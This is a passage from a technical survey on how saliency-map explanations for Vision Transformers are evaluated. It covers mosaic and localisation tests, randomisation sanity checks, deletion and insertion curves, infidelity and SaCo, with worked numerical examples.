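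Mosaics also pose a practical problem for ViTs, because either the size of the input or the scale of the objects differs from that in ordinary photographs. Arias-Duart and colleagues argue that mosaics stay close to the training data because each tile is an unaltered photograph. They kept the tiles at full size, so their mosaics were 448 by 448 pixels. A ViT-B/16 would divide such a mosaic into 784 patches, but it has learned position vectors for only 196. Halving the width and height of each tile avoids this mismatch but leaves only 49 patches per photograph, with objects at half their usual size.

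### Tiles that cannot influence the output

Rao and colleagues also developed DiFull, a mosaic test in which the correct tile is known for certain. They pass each tile through the convolutional layers separately and give it its own classification head. The logit for the top-left tile then depends only on that tile, so any saliency elsewhere must be wrong. They also put another image of the same class in the bottom-right corner. A method that marks everything resembling the target class will mark both images, although only the top-left one can affect the logit.

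Grad-CAM failed in this way because its averaged gradients give a feature the same weight in both corners. The gradient methods scored almost perfectly because the gradient of the logit with respect to the other tiles is exactly zero. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected tile changes nothing. RISE did worse because its random masks often hide parts of several tiles at once, and irrelevant pixels are scored as important because of the relevant ones visible beside them.

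These experiments used two convolutional networks, VGG11 and ResNet18. For a ViT, one could block attention between tiles and give each tile its own class token. Attention rollout would then score perfectly, even though its map doesn't depend on the target class, because no attention would cross between tiles. A perfect DiFull score is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. It shows that the map leaves out regions the model can't use, but Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't check the scores within the correct tile. The disconnected network also processes a mosaic differently from the original network, so a method might make errors on the original network that this test misses.

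### The faucet and the sink

The main objection to localisation scores is that the model may not use the object. In one example from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), the map for "sink" peaks on the faucet. The paper concludes that the network's attention falsely focuses on the faucet because sinks and faucets often appear together in photographs. It gives the same explanation for a map for "skis" that marks the ski poles.

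If that explanation is right, the map correctly shows that the network has learned a shortcut, but the pointing game counts the map as a miss. A less faithful method that marked the sink would score a hit. The same would happen with a model that relies on the background or a watermark. A localisation score is therefore closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness, with the annotator's outline used in place of a viewer's judgement.

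The example doesn't prove that the network relies on the faucet, because the only evidence is the map itself. To check, someone has to edit the photograph and measure the "sink" logit. Suppose the results are:

| | Faucet visible | Faucet painted out |
|---|---|---|
| **Sink visible** | 9 | 3 |
| **Sink painted out** | 8 | 2 |

Removing the faucet lowers the logit by 6, while removing the sink lowers it by only 1. By this measure the model relies mostly on the faucet, so a low localisation score for the sink counts in the method's favour. The same score would count against the method if the two effects were swapped.

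### Establishing reliance on the object first

Localisation scores are informative on images where the model is known to rely on the object. To find such images, a researcher can use the annotated masks to replace the object in one copy of each photograph and the background in another. An image is suitable if only replacing the object lowers the logit much. A map that places most of its saliency on the background of that image then contradicts the experimental result. On a ViT, this test could expose methods that plot the saliency of late-layer tokens at their original patches as if the tokens still represented those patches.

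The researcher must not use the saliency method under test to select the images, for example by keeping only those where removing the map's brightest region lowers the logit. The researcher must also remove the object and the background together. If either is enough for the model to predict the class, removing only one has little effect, and a map that highlights either can be defensible. Edited images may also differ from those the model was trained on, so the researcher should repeat the test with several replacements, such as different backgrounds and different ways of filling in the object.

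Another approach is to control the training data. Fresz and colleagues mention datasets with known correct explanations. For instance, one could paste objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds, so that the background contains no information about the class. A network trained on these images has little reason to use the background, although swapping backgrounds after training is still a useful check. The results apply most directly to that network, since a ViT trained on ordinary photographs may have learned to rely on the background.

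Even when the model relies on the object, a perfect localisation score may be the wrong target. If the object accounts for most of the logit and the background for the rest, a faithful map should have some saliency on the background. The object's outline also doesn't show which of its parts matter to the model, so a map that marks only a dog's legs would get a perfect score in the pointing game and the Weighting Game even if the model recognises the dog by its head.

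## Maps that pass both tests without explaining the model

Suppose a saliency method draws the same bright disc in the middle of every map, whatever the model, image or target class. Under noise or a change of contrast, its Max-Sensitivity is 0, and its SSIM and top-k overlap are both 1, although a test that realigns the maps after a shift would penalise it because the disc doesn't move with the image. The maps explain nothing about the model, so stability alone isn't sufficient for faithfulness.

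This method fails the random logit test because its maps for "dog" and "cat" are identical. A more elaborate method can pass both kinds of test and still be unrelated to the model.

### A segmenter in place of the classifier

Take a second network, g, whose only job is to segment images. Given an image and the name of a class, it returns 1 for every pixel on an object of that class and 0 for every other pixel. Now present its output as the explanation of a ViT's logit:

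$$M(x, c) = g(x, c)$$

The formula doesn't contain $F_c$, and nobody needs to run the ViT to compute the map.

A good segmenter gives nearly the same outline when the image becomes slightly noisier or darker. If the image rotates, the outline rotates with the object, so the method also scores well once the outlines are realigned. Its localisation scores are close to perfect.

For class sensitivity, if a dog and a cat each cover 20% of a photograph and their outlines don't overlap, the cosine similarity of the two maps is 0. Their SSIM is about 0.6, because both maps are blank in the remaining 60% of the image. That is still within the range of 0.4 to 0.8 that Sixt and colleagues measured for the more class-sensitive methods on VGG-16.

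Two ViTs might both recognise cows in ordinary photographs, one by the animal and the other by the grass. The segmenter would give the same map for both, which would be right for the first ViT only by chance and wrong for the second. A method can therefore be stable and class-consistent without being faithful.

The segmenter is an extreme case, but some published methods resemble it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps for a convolutional network with the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output, especially those from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values at each step of the backward pass. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that some saliency methods may in effect be doing image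 processing, such as edge detection or segmentation.

### A faithful map that has to change

Stability isn't strictly necessary for faithfulness either. Consider a model with two input features and the output

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$$

At (1.00, 0.99), the first feature sets the output, and lowering the second has no effect. At (0.99, 1.00), the roles are reversed. The two inputs are 0.014 apart and the output is 1.00 for both, but the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The local Lipschitz estimate is therefore at least 100. The Integrated Gradients attribution, with a baseline of (0, 0), also changes from (1.00, 0) to (0, 1.00).

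A prediction filter doesn't remove this pair. If f is the "dog" logit and the "cat" logit is always 0.5, both inputs have the same predicted class and probability. Relative output stability makes the problem worse, because the logits don't change and only the small constant in its denominator keeps the score finite.

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, note that an explanation's robustness depends partly on the curvature of the model's function, although some methods produce maps that change faster than the function does. Here the change comes from the model, because the max function has a sharp bend where the two features are equal. Subhash and colleagues say robustness matters because people often assume that an explanation for one input also applies to similar inputs. That assumption is false in this example, and a map that changes helps people avoid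 making it.

A defender of stability could reply that an explanation should cover a neighbourhood rather than a single point, as SmoothGrad's does. If the noise in each feature is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the score of the first feature is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second feature gets the rest, so the scores sum to 1:

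| σ | Map at (1.00, 0.99) | Map at (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) |
| 0.01 | (0.76, 0.24) | (0.24, 0.76) |
| 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) |

With σ = 0.1 the map is almost stable. It is also the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at each point is the average of f over the noise. SHAP gives similar values, (0.505, 0.495) for the first input with a baseline of zero, because it averages over the orders in which the features can be added.

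The reply works for somebody who wants to know which features matter for inputs like this one. The smoothed map would mislead somebody who wants to know why the model gave this output for this input, because lowering the second feature from 0.99 to zero doesn't change the output. Both maps can be faithful, but to different things, and a stability score doesn't show which one the user needs. A smoothed map should at least come with its value of σ.

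Attention can produce a similar switch in a ViT. Suppose two patches show the two wheels of a car and have the same value vector v. A head adds 0.9v to its output whether it gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.8. A small change in lighting could therefore move the attention from one wheel to the other without changing the head's output. How often this happens in trained ViTs has to be measured.

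### Replacing the weights with random ones

The segmenter's map doesn't depend on the ViT's weights, and this is how the parameter randomisation test exposes it. Adebayo and colleagues introduced the test, which has three steps:

1. Compute the map for an image and a target class with the trained model.
2. Replace the model's learned weights with random values and compute the map again for the same image and class.
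3. Compare the two maps.

If the maps are nearly the same, the method can't be showing what the model learned. The bright disc and the segmenter both fail because their maps have a similarity of exactly 1.

In the cascading version, the researcher randomises the output layer, then also the layer below it, and so on down to the input, comparing the maps at every stage. In the independent version, the researcher randomises only one layer at a time, while the others keep their learned weights.

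When a ViT is randomised starting from the linear head, the attention rollout map at first stays exactly the same, because rollout doesn't use the head, although the logits are now meaningless. The map changes once the randomisation reaches the attention layers. Rollout can therefore pass the test when the whole network is randomised, even though it takes no target class.

Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity with SSIM, Spearman correlation with and without the signs of the attribution scores, and the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which describe the directions of edges. On image classifiers without attention, the maps from the gradient method and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM did not.

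For Integrated Gradients the verdict depended on the similarity score. A bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of the network had become random, and SSIM stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately. A linear model shows how this can happen. Let the image be (0, 0, 1, 0.5), the learned weights (2, 1, −1, 3) and the random weights (−1, 2, 2, −1). With each pixel multiplied by its weight, the maps are

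$$(0,\ 0,\ -1,\ 1.5) \quad\text{and}\quad (0,\ 0,\ 2,\ -0.5)$$

The two maps have a cosine similarity of −0.74, or +0.74 if we take absolute values first. Both maps are correctly zero at the first two pixels, because those pixels are black and a black pixel contributes nothing relative to a black baseline in either model. A faithful method can therefore produce maps that keep some similarity after randomisation.

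### When a faithful map survives

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of task can determine the result of a sanity check. A handwritten digit is usually the only thing in its image, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it. A faithful method would then mark the digit for both. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it influences both the trained model and the images used in the test.

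They therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one task, they paired a photograph from one group of five classes with a photograph from another group, in random positions, and only the photograph from the first group determined the label. Guided Backpropagation marked only the relevant photograph for a ResNet-18 trained on these pairs, but it marked both photographs for a random network.

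Guided Backpropagation thus passed a version of the test it had failed in 2018. The evidence is example maps rather than average scores, but it shows that the method can depend on the weights. It doesn't show that the maps depend on the target class, because training may have made the lower layers less responsive to the second group of photographs, whichever class the map explains.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found further reasons within the network for maps to stay similar after randomisation. Cascading randomisation starts at the output, so the lower layers keep their learned weights until late in the test. The partly randomised network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the unchanged lower part and g is the random upper part. If φ doesn't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, g can't either, so a faithful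 map is close to zero there before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised the upper part of a VGG-16, the LRP maps still marked the outline of a fish and left the lake nearly blank.

Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose two groups of activations, equal in size, feed into a neuron with random weights, and every activation in the first group is ten times as large as any in the second. When the first group's contribution is positive, the second group's exceeds it in only about 3% of cases. This result assumes non-negative activations, as in ReLU networks. It may not apply to ViTs, which also have negative activations and use layer normalisation to rescale each token before every step.

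Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34 and found that the new logits still correlated with the old ones. The LRP map hardly changed, because most of the relevance passed through the residual connection around that layer. A ViT has the same kind of connection around every attention step and every MLP. If randomising one of these steps barely changes the output, a faithful map should barely change either, so researchers should report the change in output alongside the change in the map.

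### Noise gets the best score

Binder and colleagues show that ranking saliency methods by how much their maps change under randomisation favours noise. Suppose a method returns new random values between 0 and 1 each time it runs. The covariance between two such maps is zero on average, so with the constants used in FASS their expected SSIM is about 0.005. This score is nearly perfect under such a ranking, although the maps contain no information about either network.

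Gradients of deep networks are noisy, which gives them an advantage when methods are ranked by a randomisation test. On convolutional networks, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than plain gradients under randomisation but better in an occlusion test. Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the randomisation test only to check whether the weights affect the map at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

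Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Smooth MPRT (short for Model Parameter Randomisation Test) averages the maps for 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing the two networks, which removes much of the noise. Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the maps directly. It sorts the scores of each map into bins, computes the entropy ξ from the share $p_i$ of scores in each bin, and reports the relative increase after the whole network becomes random:

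$$\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{\xi_{\text{random}} - \xi_{\text{trained}}}{\xi_{\text{trained}}}$$

For example, if the trained network's map has 90 patches in the lowest bin and 10 in the highest, its entropy is 0.33. If randomisation spreads the patches evenly over ten bins, the entropy rises to 2.30, which gives a score of about 6. The segmenter's map doesn't change, so its score is 0.

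However, the entropy that Efficient MPRT measures depends only on the values in the map, not on their positions. If randomisation moves the ten bright patches from the dog to the sky, the score is also 0, even though the map depends on the weights. A low score therefore does not prove that a method is bad.

The improvements are modest, and the experiments include no ViT. Smoothing reduced the largest gap in SSIM between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. With Efficient MPRT, Guided Backpropagation ranked above plain gradients. Random maps ranked lower than in the original test, but in some settings they still ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP. Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliably the tests respond to small and large disturbances. At least one of the repaired tests did better than the original in all 16 comparisons,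 often by less than the standard deviation.

Every saliency method they tried changed at least somewhat when the weights were randomised, so all of them pass if the test only requires a change. But even this weak test can catch a failure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces several saliency methods and reports that the maps from one of them, SplitLRP, barely changed after randomisation, with a HOG similarity of about 0.99 and a Spearman correlation of about 1.00. Two of its other methods, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, changed more than all the established methods in the comparison. The paper takes this as evidence that they depend strongly on the learned weights and on the model's decision process. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because random noise would have changed just as much.

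### Randomised Vision Transformers

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) adapts a version of LRP to attention layers. On a ViT-B/16, the basic form of this method was the most stable in the main comparison, with the lowest Max-Sensitivity (0.166, against 1.290 for the gradient method). But after complete randomisation of the weights, its maps kept a Spearman correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of all the methods tested. One method can't establish a general trend, but this result shows that a method can score very well on stability even when its maps depend relatively weakly on the weights.

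Maps from masking methods can stay somewhat similar after randomisation for a reason unrelated to the weights. LIME takes its segment borders from the image rather than the network, so the edges in its maps can remain even if the segments' scores change completely.

*Playing the Network Backward* also compares the backward passes. It treats each one as a probability distribution over paths from the logit back to the pixels, and measures the distance between the distributions for the trained and the randomised network. This distance rose almost to the level found between two unrelated random networks, even where the maps stayed partly similar. The method's calculation had changed, but adding up the paths for each pixel hid much of the change, so a user who sees only the map still can't tell that the network is random.

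The choice of similarity score matters on ViTs too. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a small ViT for medical images produces its own saliency map as part of its computation. The maps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests a clear failure, but the rank correlation between patches was negative and the overlap between the top 10% of patches was 0.109, about what chance would give.

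Smooth maps without negative values have a high cosine similarity almost regardless of the order of their patches. The maps (3, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 3, 0, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and adding 10 to every entry raises it to 0.99. The rank correlation and the top-patch overlap are better evidence here, and they indicate that the map does depend on the weights.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomised ten randomly chosen layers in ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/16, and treated a larger change in the map as a sign that the method depends on the learned weights. Because only some layers were randomised, residual connections may have preserved much of the output, so a small change in the map wouldn't necessarily count against a method. The experiment also used only 32 photographs of pets, which is too few for a fine comparison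 of methods.

Some ViT studies judge the results of randomization tests by eye. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) shows maps from a small ViT that break up as its attention layers are randomized, and concludes that its method is sensitive to the model's parameters. The pictures support that conclusion, but they can't show whether the original maps were faithful.

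### A segmenter that reads the label

The segmenter would also pass the randomisation test if it first ran the ViT and then outlined the object of the predicted class. With random weights, the ViT would usually predict a different class, so the map would change.

In this form the method ignores the target class and fails the random logit test. A modified version outlines the target class if that class is among the ViT's five highest logits and the object is in the image, and otherwise returns random noise. On a photograph of a dog and a cat that both make the top five, it outlines the dog for "dog" and the cat for "cat". For "toaster" it returns noise, which resembles neither outline. When the weights are randomized, "dog" has only about a 0.5% chance of remaining among the top five of a thousand classes, so the method nearly always returns noise instead of the outline.

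The prediction filter helps this method too, because on every pair that passes, the segmenter draws a stable outline of the predicted class.

| Method | Stable | Class-sensitive | Falls on the object | Changes with random weights | Shows what the model uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright disc | Yes | No | Sometimes | No | No |
| Segmenter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Segmenter that reads the label | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
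| Gradient of max(x₁, x₂) | No | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Yes |

The label-reading segmenter's maps reflect which classes the ViT favours but not why it favours them. The segmenter is the visual equivalent of the separate text generator that produces excellent reasons for another model's decisions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

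As long as both cow classifiers rank "cow" among their top five classes, the label-reading segmenter outlines the cow for both, although one of them relies on the grass. Randomising the weights of either classifier changes the map but does not reveal this difference. Replacing the grass with sand would reveal it, because the "cow" logit would fall sharply only in the classifier that relies on the grass.

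## Tests that remove or restore parts of the image

In a perturbation test, the researcher uses a saliency map to choose which parts of an image to remove or restore, then checks whether the model's output changes as the map implies. The researcher doesn't need to suspect a particular shortcut beforehand, as they would when replacing grass with sand to test whether the model relies on the grass.

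### Deletion and insertion curves

In a deletion test, the researcher sorts the N patches of an image by salience, replaces the top patch with a neutral fill such as grey, and records the model's probability for the target class. The researcher then replaces the second patch as well, then the third, until only fill remains. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) writes $x_{\{i_1,\dots,i_k\}}$ for the image with the k most salient parts replaced. If we count the original image as k = 0, the area under the curve is the average probability:

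$$\text{Deletion}(x) = \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{k=0}^{N} p_c\big(x_{\{i_1,\dots,i_k\}}\big)$$

A lower area is better because it means the probability fell early. An insertion test starts from an image of pure fill and restores the most salient patches first, so a higher area is better.

The researcher can also delete the least salient patches first, and the probability should then stay high for a long time. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) calls the two orders "most relevant first" and "least relevant first". Deleting the least relevant patches first produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order, because restoring only the top three patches is the same as deleting all the others. The areas under the two curves are therefore equal, as long as the fill for each patch doesn't depend on which other patches are missing. *Towards Symbolic XAI*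 (2024) describes the same symmetry for text.

Methods can rank differently under the two deletion orders. Su and Luo scored each method by taking the area under the curve when the least relevant patches are deleted first and subtracting the area when the most relevant are deleted first. On ImageNet, AG-CAM did slightly better than their own method, BiCAM, when the most relevant patches were deleted first (0.161 against 0.165). BiCAM had the better overall score only because it did better in the other order (0.548 against 0.530).

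All these curves depend only on how the patches rank by score. Scores of (100, 3, 2, 1) and (4, 3, 2, 1) give the same curve, although the first map gives one patch far more importance than the rest.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced a measure that uses the scores themselves:

$$\text{Infidelity}(x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top M(x) - [F_c(x) - F_c(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

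Here $I$ is a random change that the researcher subtracts from the image, and $\mathbb{E}_I$ is the average over many such changes. The first term is the logit drop predicted from the map, and the square bracket contains the actual drop, so lower infidelity is better.

If we describe an image only by which patches are visible, with 1 for a visible patch and 0 for a missing one, the predicted drop in the logit is the sum of the removed patches' scores. For two patches with scores of 0.5 and 0.2, the predicted drop from removing both is 0.7. If the logit falls by only 0.4, the squared error is 0.09.

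The map with the lowest infidelity depends on which changes the researcher chooses. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient is optimal for tiny changes to one pixel at a time. For setting one pixel at a time to zero, the optimal map is equivalent to occlusion of single pixels. For a particular weighting of random subsets, it is equivalent to the Shapley values on which SHAP is based. A low infidelity therefore means that a map accurately predicts the effect of one kind of change. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing whole squares, because deleting scattered pixels removes little information when their neighbours remain visible.

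Infidelity also depends on the units of the map. Multiplying the scores in the example by ten raises the predicted drop to 7 and the squared error from 0.09 to 43.56, although their order and proportions stay the same. Grad-CAM's scores aren't in units of the logit, so its maps get a worse infidelity score unless the researcher first rescales each one. Faithfulness correlation avoids this problem by correlating predicted with actual drops, but Nishankar and colleagues found that it barely distinguished between saliency methods.

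### SaCo step by step

The Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), which Wu and colleagues published in 2024, removes groups of pixels separately instead of cumulatively. They object that in an ordinary deletion test the least salient pixels disappear only after everything else has gone, so the test can't compare their effect with that of the most salient ones. The algorithm is:

1. Sort the pixels by salience and divide them into K groups of equal size, normally ten.
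2. Add up the salience scores in each group.
3. For each group, replace only its pixels with the mean value of the image, and record how far the probability of the predicted class falls.
4. Compare every pair of groups. If the more salient group has at least as large an effect, add the difference in salience to the total. Otherwise, subtract it.
5. Divide the total by the sum of all the differences in salience.

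The result lies between −1 and 1. For three groups with salience 6, 3 and 1 and effects 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, the calculation is:

| Salience of the two groups | Difference in salience | Effects | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3 | 3 | 0.4 and 0.1 | +3 |
| 6 and 1 | 5 | 0.4 and 0.2 | +5 |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 0.1 and 0.2 | −2 |

The total is 6 and the differences sum to 10, so SaCo is 6/10 = 0.6.

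Multiplying every score by ten or adding a constant to every pixel's score doesn't change the result, because the groups have equal sizes and only differences between scores matter. The size of the effects doesn't matter either, so effects of 0.201, 0.199 and 0.200 also give 0.6, although the three groups matter almost equally. Wu and colleagues require a larger gap in salience to correspond to a larger gap in influence, but SaCo checks only which of two groups has the larger effect.

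### Why random maps can do well

Wu and colleagues tested ten saliency methods on three ViTs and three datasets, including ImageNet. They compared SaCo with four established metrics. Three of these delete the most salient pixels first, and the fourth deletes the least salient first. As a control, they used a map that gives every pixel an independent random score.

On the established metrics, the random map performed about as well as many real methods. In some comparisons it beat Partial LRP, Transformer Attribution (which combines relevance propagation with gradients) and ATTCAT (which combines attention with token gradients). Its SaCo score was close to zero, while most real methods had positive scores.

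One of their examples shows how the established metrics can fail to distinguish between maps. Deleting the top 30% of pixels from a photograph of a linnet lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9, whether the pixels were ranked by Transformer Attribution, raw attention or the random map, so the seven remaining steps could hardly separate the three.

The random map probably also has an advantage because it scatters the deleted pixels. In a ViT with 16-pixel patches, deleting 10% of the pixels at random greys out about 26 of the 256 pixels in every patch. A map that assigns scores by patch concentrates the same deletions in about a tenth of the patches and leaves the others intact. Random deletion can therefore damage the whole input before it removes much of the object.

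This would also explain a strange result for Integrated Gradients, whose maps tend to be noisy at the pixel level. It was the best method on all three metrics that delete the most salient pixels first and the worst on the one that deletes the least salient first. If scattered deletions make the probability fall quickly in either order, Integrated Gradients would score well on the first three metrics and badly on the fourth. Subtracting one area from the other, as Su and Luo do, should remove much of this effect. A random map then has an expected score of zero, as it does under SaCo.

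SaCo doesn't separate every method from random maps. On ImageNet, LRP scored only 0.012 with ten groups. The number of groups also affects the ranking:

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-MM | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| ATTCAT | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
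| LRP | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

With five groups, Transformer Attribution is far ahead of ATTCAT. With twenty, ATTCAT is ahead and almost level with Transformer-MM.

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, later measured how far deletion separates real methods from a random choice of pixels. They altered between 10% and 50% of each image, rescaled the methods' results to a common range, and took the distance between the real methods' average and the random result. On ViT-B/16, the distance was 0.19 when they deleted the pixels and 0.54 when they filled them with the mean colour. On three convolutional networks, filling with the mean colour gave a distance of 0.22 or less.

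The larger distance on the ViT is compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding, because an average over methods can be well above the random result even if one or two methods are below it. The separation depends on the fill and the model, so a poor result with one fill doesn't show that deletion can never distinguish real maps from random ones.

### What the fill does to the result

A deletion test is informative only if the model's output falls because information is missing, but it can also fall because the altered image looks unlike anything in the training data. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) blacked out 16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 classified one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. Across the dataset, its predictions shifted towards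 a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was missing, most of the changed predictions were unrelated to the picture.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) also used random masks to show that isolated missing pixels can by themselves lower a convolutional network's score. Cohen and colleagues found that randomly placed deletions could also change a ViT's predictions, even when most of the image was still visible.

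Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) show in *Back to the Baseline* that the fill used to replace deleted pixels can determine which saliency method scores best. They ran the deletion test on more than 15 methods with a ResNet-50 and 2,000 ImageNet images, and the ranking changed greatly between fills such as black, the mean colour and noise. They report the same instability for a ViT.

The problem occurs even in a linear model, where the logit is $\sum_i w_i x_i$. Picard and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients and occlusion are among the optimal methods when the fill is zero. With uniform noise added to the pixels instead, the gradient method and SmoothGrad are optimal. Each fill tests the kind of importance that its optimal methods measure. Setting a pixel to zero removes its contribution $w_i x_i$, while added noise tests only its weight $w_i$.

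Insertion gave more stable rankings on the ResNet-50, but because of a flaw in the test. It starts from pure fill, and 80% of its score came from images far from the training data, so a method could do well by quickly making the image look normal. The network also confidently predicted a class for most images that contained only fill.

Blurring a region keeps the image more natural but leaves information behind. Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the class in images they had blurred completely. Picard and colleagues found the same trade-off in every existing fill they tried. They propose generating, for each model, a fill that produces no activation in the model's second-to-last layer. This improves the trade-off but does not eliminate it.

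Cohen and colleagues instead mask the most salient patches and have an image generator fill them with the class that the model ranked second. The saliency map gets credit only if the model then predicts that class. This avoids testing the model on images with blank patches, but it measures something different from removal. If the generator paints a cat over part of a dog, a prediction of "cat" may show only that the model recognizes the new cat, not that it had relied on the pixels underneath. The score also includes a weight that compares the saliency maps before and after the change, so the method being evaluated affects its own score.

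### Dropping patch tokens

With a ViT, a researcher can remove image patches without filling the gaps. After the patches have become tokens with position vectors, the researcher deletes the unwanted tokens and passes the rest, with their original position vectors, through the attention layers, which accept a sequence of any length. A standard convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so the researcher has to fill the gap with other values.

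Jain and colleagues compared dropping tokens on ViT-S, a small ViT, with blacking out patches on a ResNet-50. The ViT often kept its original prediction after losing large parts of the image, and when the prediction changed, it was usually to a related class. Blacking out patches also harmed the ViT's predictions less than the ResNet's, but dropping tokens harmed them even less.

They then used both networks to evaluate LIME by deleting the highest-ranked patches and counting how many predictions changed. They compared four rankings: the network's own LIME map, the map of an identical network trained from a different random start, the map of the other architecture, and a random ranking. On the ResNet-50, all four changed predictions at about the same rate. On the ViT, the network's own map changed the most predictions, followed by the map from the second ViT, while the ResNet's map and the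 random ranking changed few.

This is strong evidence that the test detects something specific to the model. It is weaker evidence about how LIME compares with other methods, because LIME learned its scores on the ViT by dropping tokens, the same operation that the test used. Any method that predicts the effects of token dropping has an advantage in such a test.

Dropping tokens removes the fill, but the input may still be unfamiliar to a ViT trained only on complete images, which always have 196 patch tokens. To test this, Jain and colleagues retrained the ViT with half the patches missing. When patches were removed, the retrained model kept its predictions at nearly the same rate as the original. This suggests that the unfamiliar input matters little for the small ViTs they trained, but other ViTs may not tolerate missing tokens as well. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in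 Vision Transformers* (2025) goes too far in claiming that token dropping causes no missingness bias, since it relies mainly on the same earlier work and a few example images.

If a researcher drops exactly the patches that cover a dog, the position vectors of the remaining tokens still reveal the dog's outline. The remaining tokens also share the attention that the missing ones would have received. A drop in the "dog" logit can therefore come partly from a change in how the model combines the rest of the image.

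The procedure works only for whole patches, so if the map distinguishes between pixels within a patch, the researcher has to average their scores and lose that detail. Models such as Swin, which arrange their tokens in windows, need changes before they can accept an incomplete grid. In a plain ViT, the researcher has to remove the tokens before the first layer, because by the last layer information from a patch has spread to other tokens, and removing its token there would leave some of the patch's content in the model.

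### When either of two patches is enough

Removing patches one at a time can fail to show which ones the model uses, even if the removal is perfect. Suppose an image has four patches, A to D, and the model's score is 1 if A or B is visible and 0 otherwise. Removing either A or B alone doesn't change the score, because the other is enough. Occlusion therefore gives A and B an attribution of zero, the same as the irrelevant patches C and D.

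Shapley values average each patch's contribution over the two orders in which we can add A and B. If we add A first, A raises the score from 0 to 1 and B adds nothing. If we add B first, B gets all the credit. Each patch therefore gets 0.5.

The choice of removals in infidelity produces the same disagreement, even though the model does not change. If the researcher removes only one patch at a time, the best scores for A and B are (0, 0). If the researcher removes A alone, B alone or both together with equal probability, the best scores are (1/3, 1/3). As removing both becomes more likely, they approach (0.5, 0.5).

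Deletion and insertion differ in whether they require a map to find all the redundant evidence. The table compares two rankings on this model and on a second model that needs both A and B:

| Model | Ranking | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either patch is enough | A, B, C, D | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Either patch is enough | A, C, D, B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
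| Both patches are necessary | A, B, C, D | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Both patches are necessary | A, C, D, B | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When either of two patches, A or B, is enough for the model to recognize the class, a map that finds only A gets the best possible insertion area, but its deletion area is twice as large as necessary. When the model needs both patches, the same map gets the best possible deletion area and the worst insertion area. Researchers should report the two scores separately, because their average doesn't show which kind of evidence the map missed.

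Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove more generally that any two of the measures infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when only the selected features remain, and comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when those features are removed. They conclude that the general idea of faithfulness leaves some choices open, and that researchers have to justify those choices by the explanation's purpose. Wu and colleagues use "comprehensiveness" differently, for deleting the least salient pixels first.

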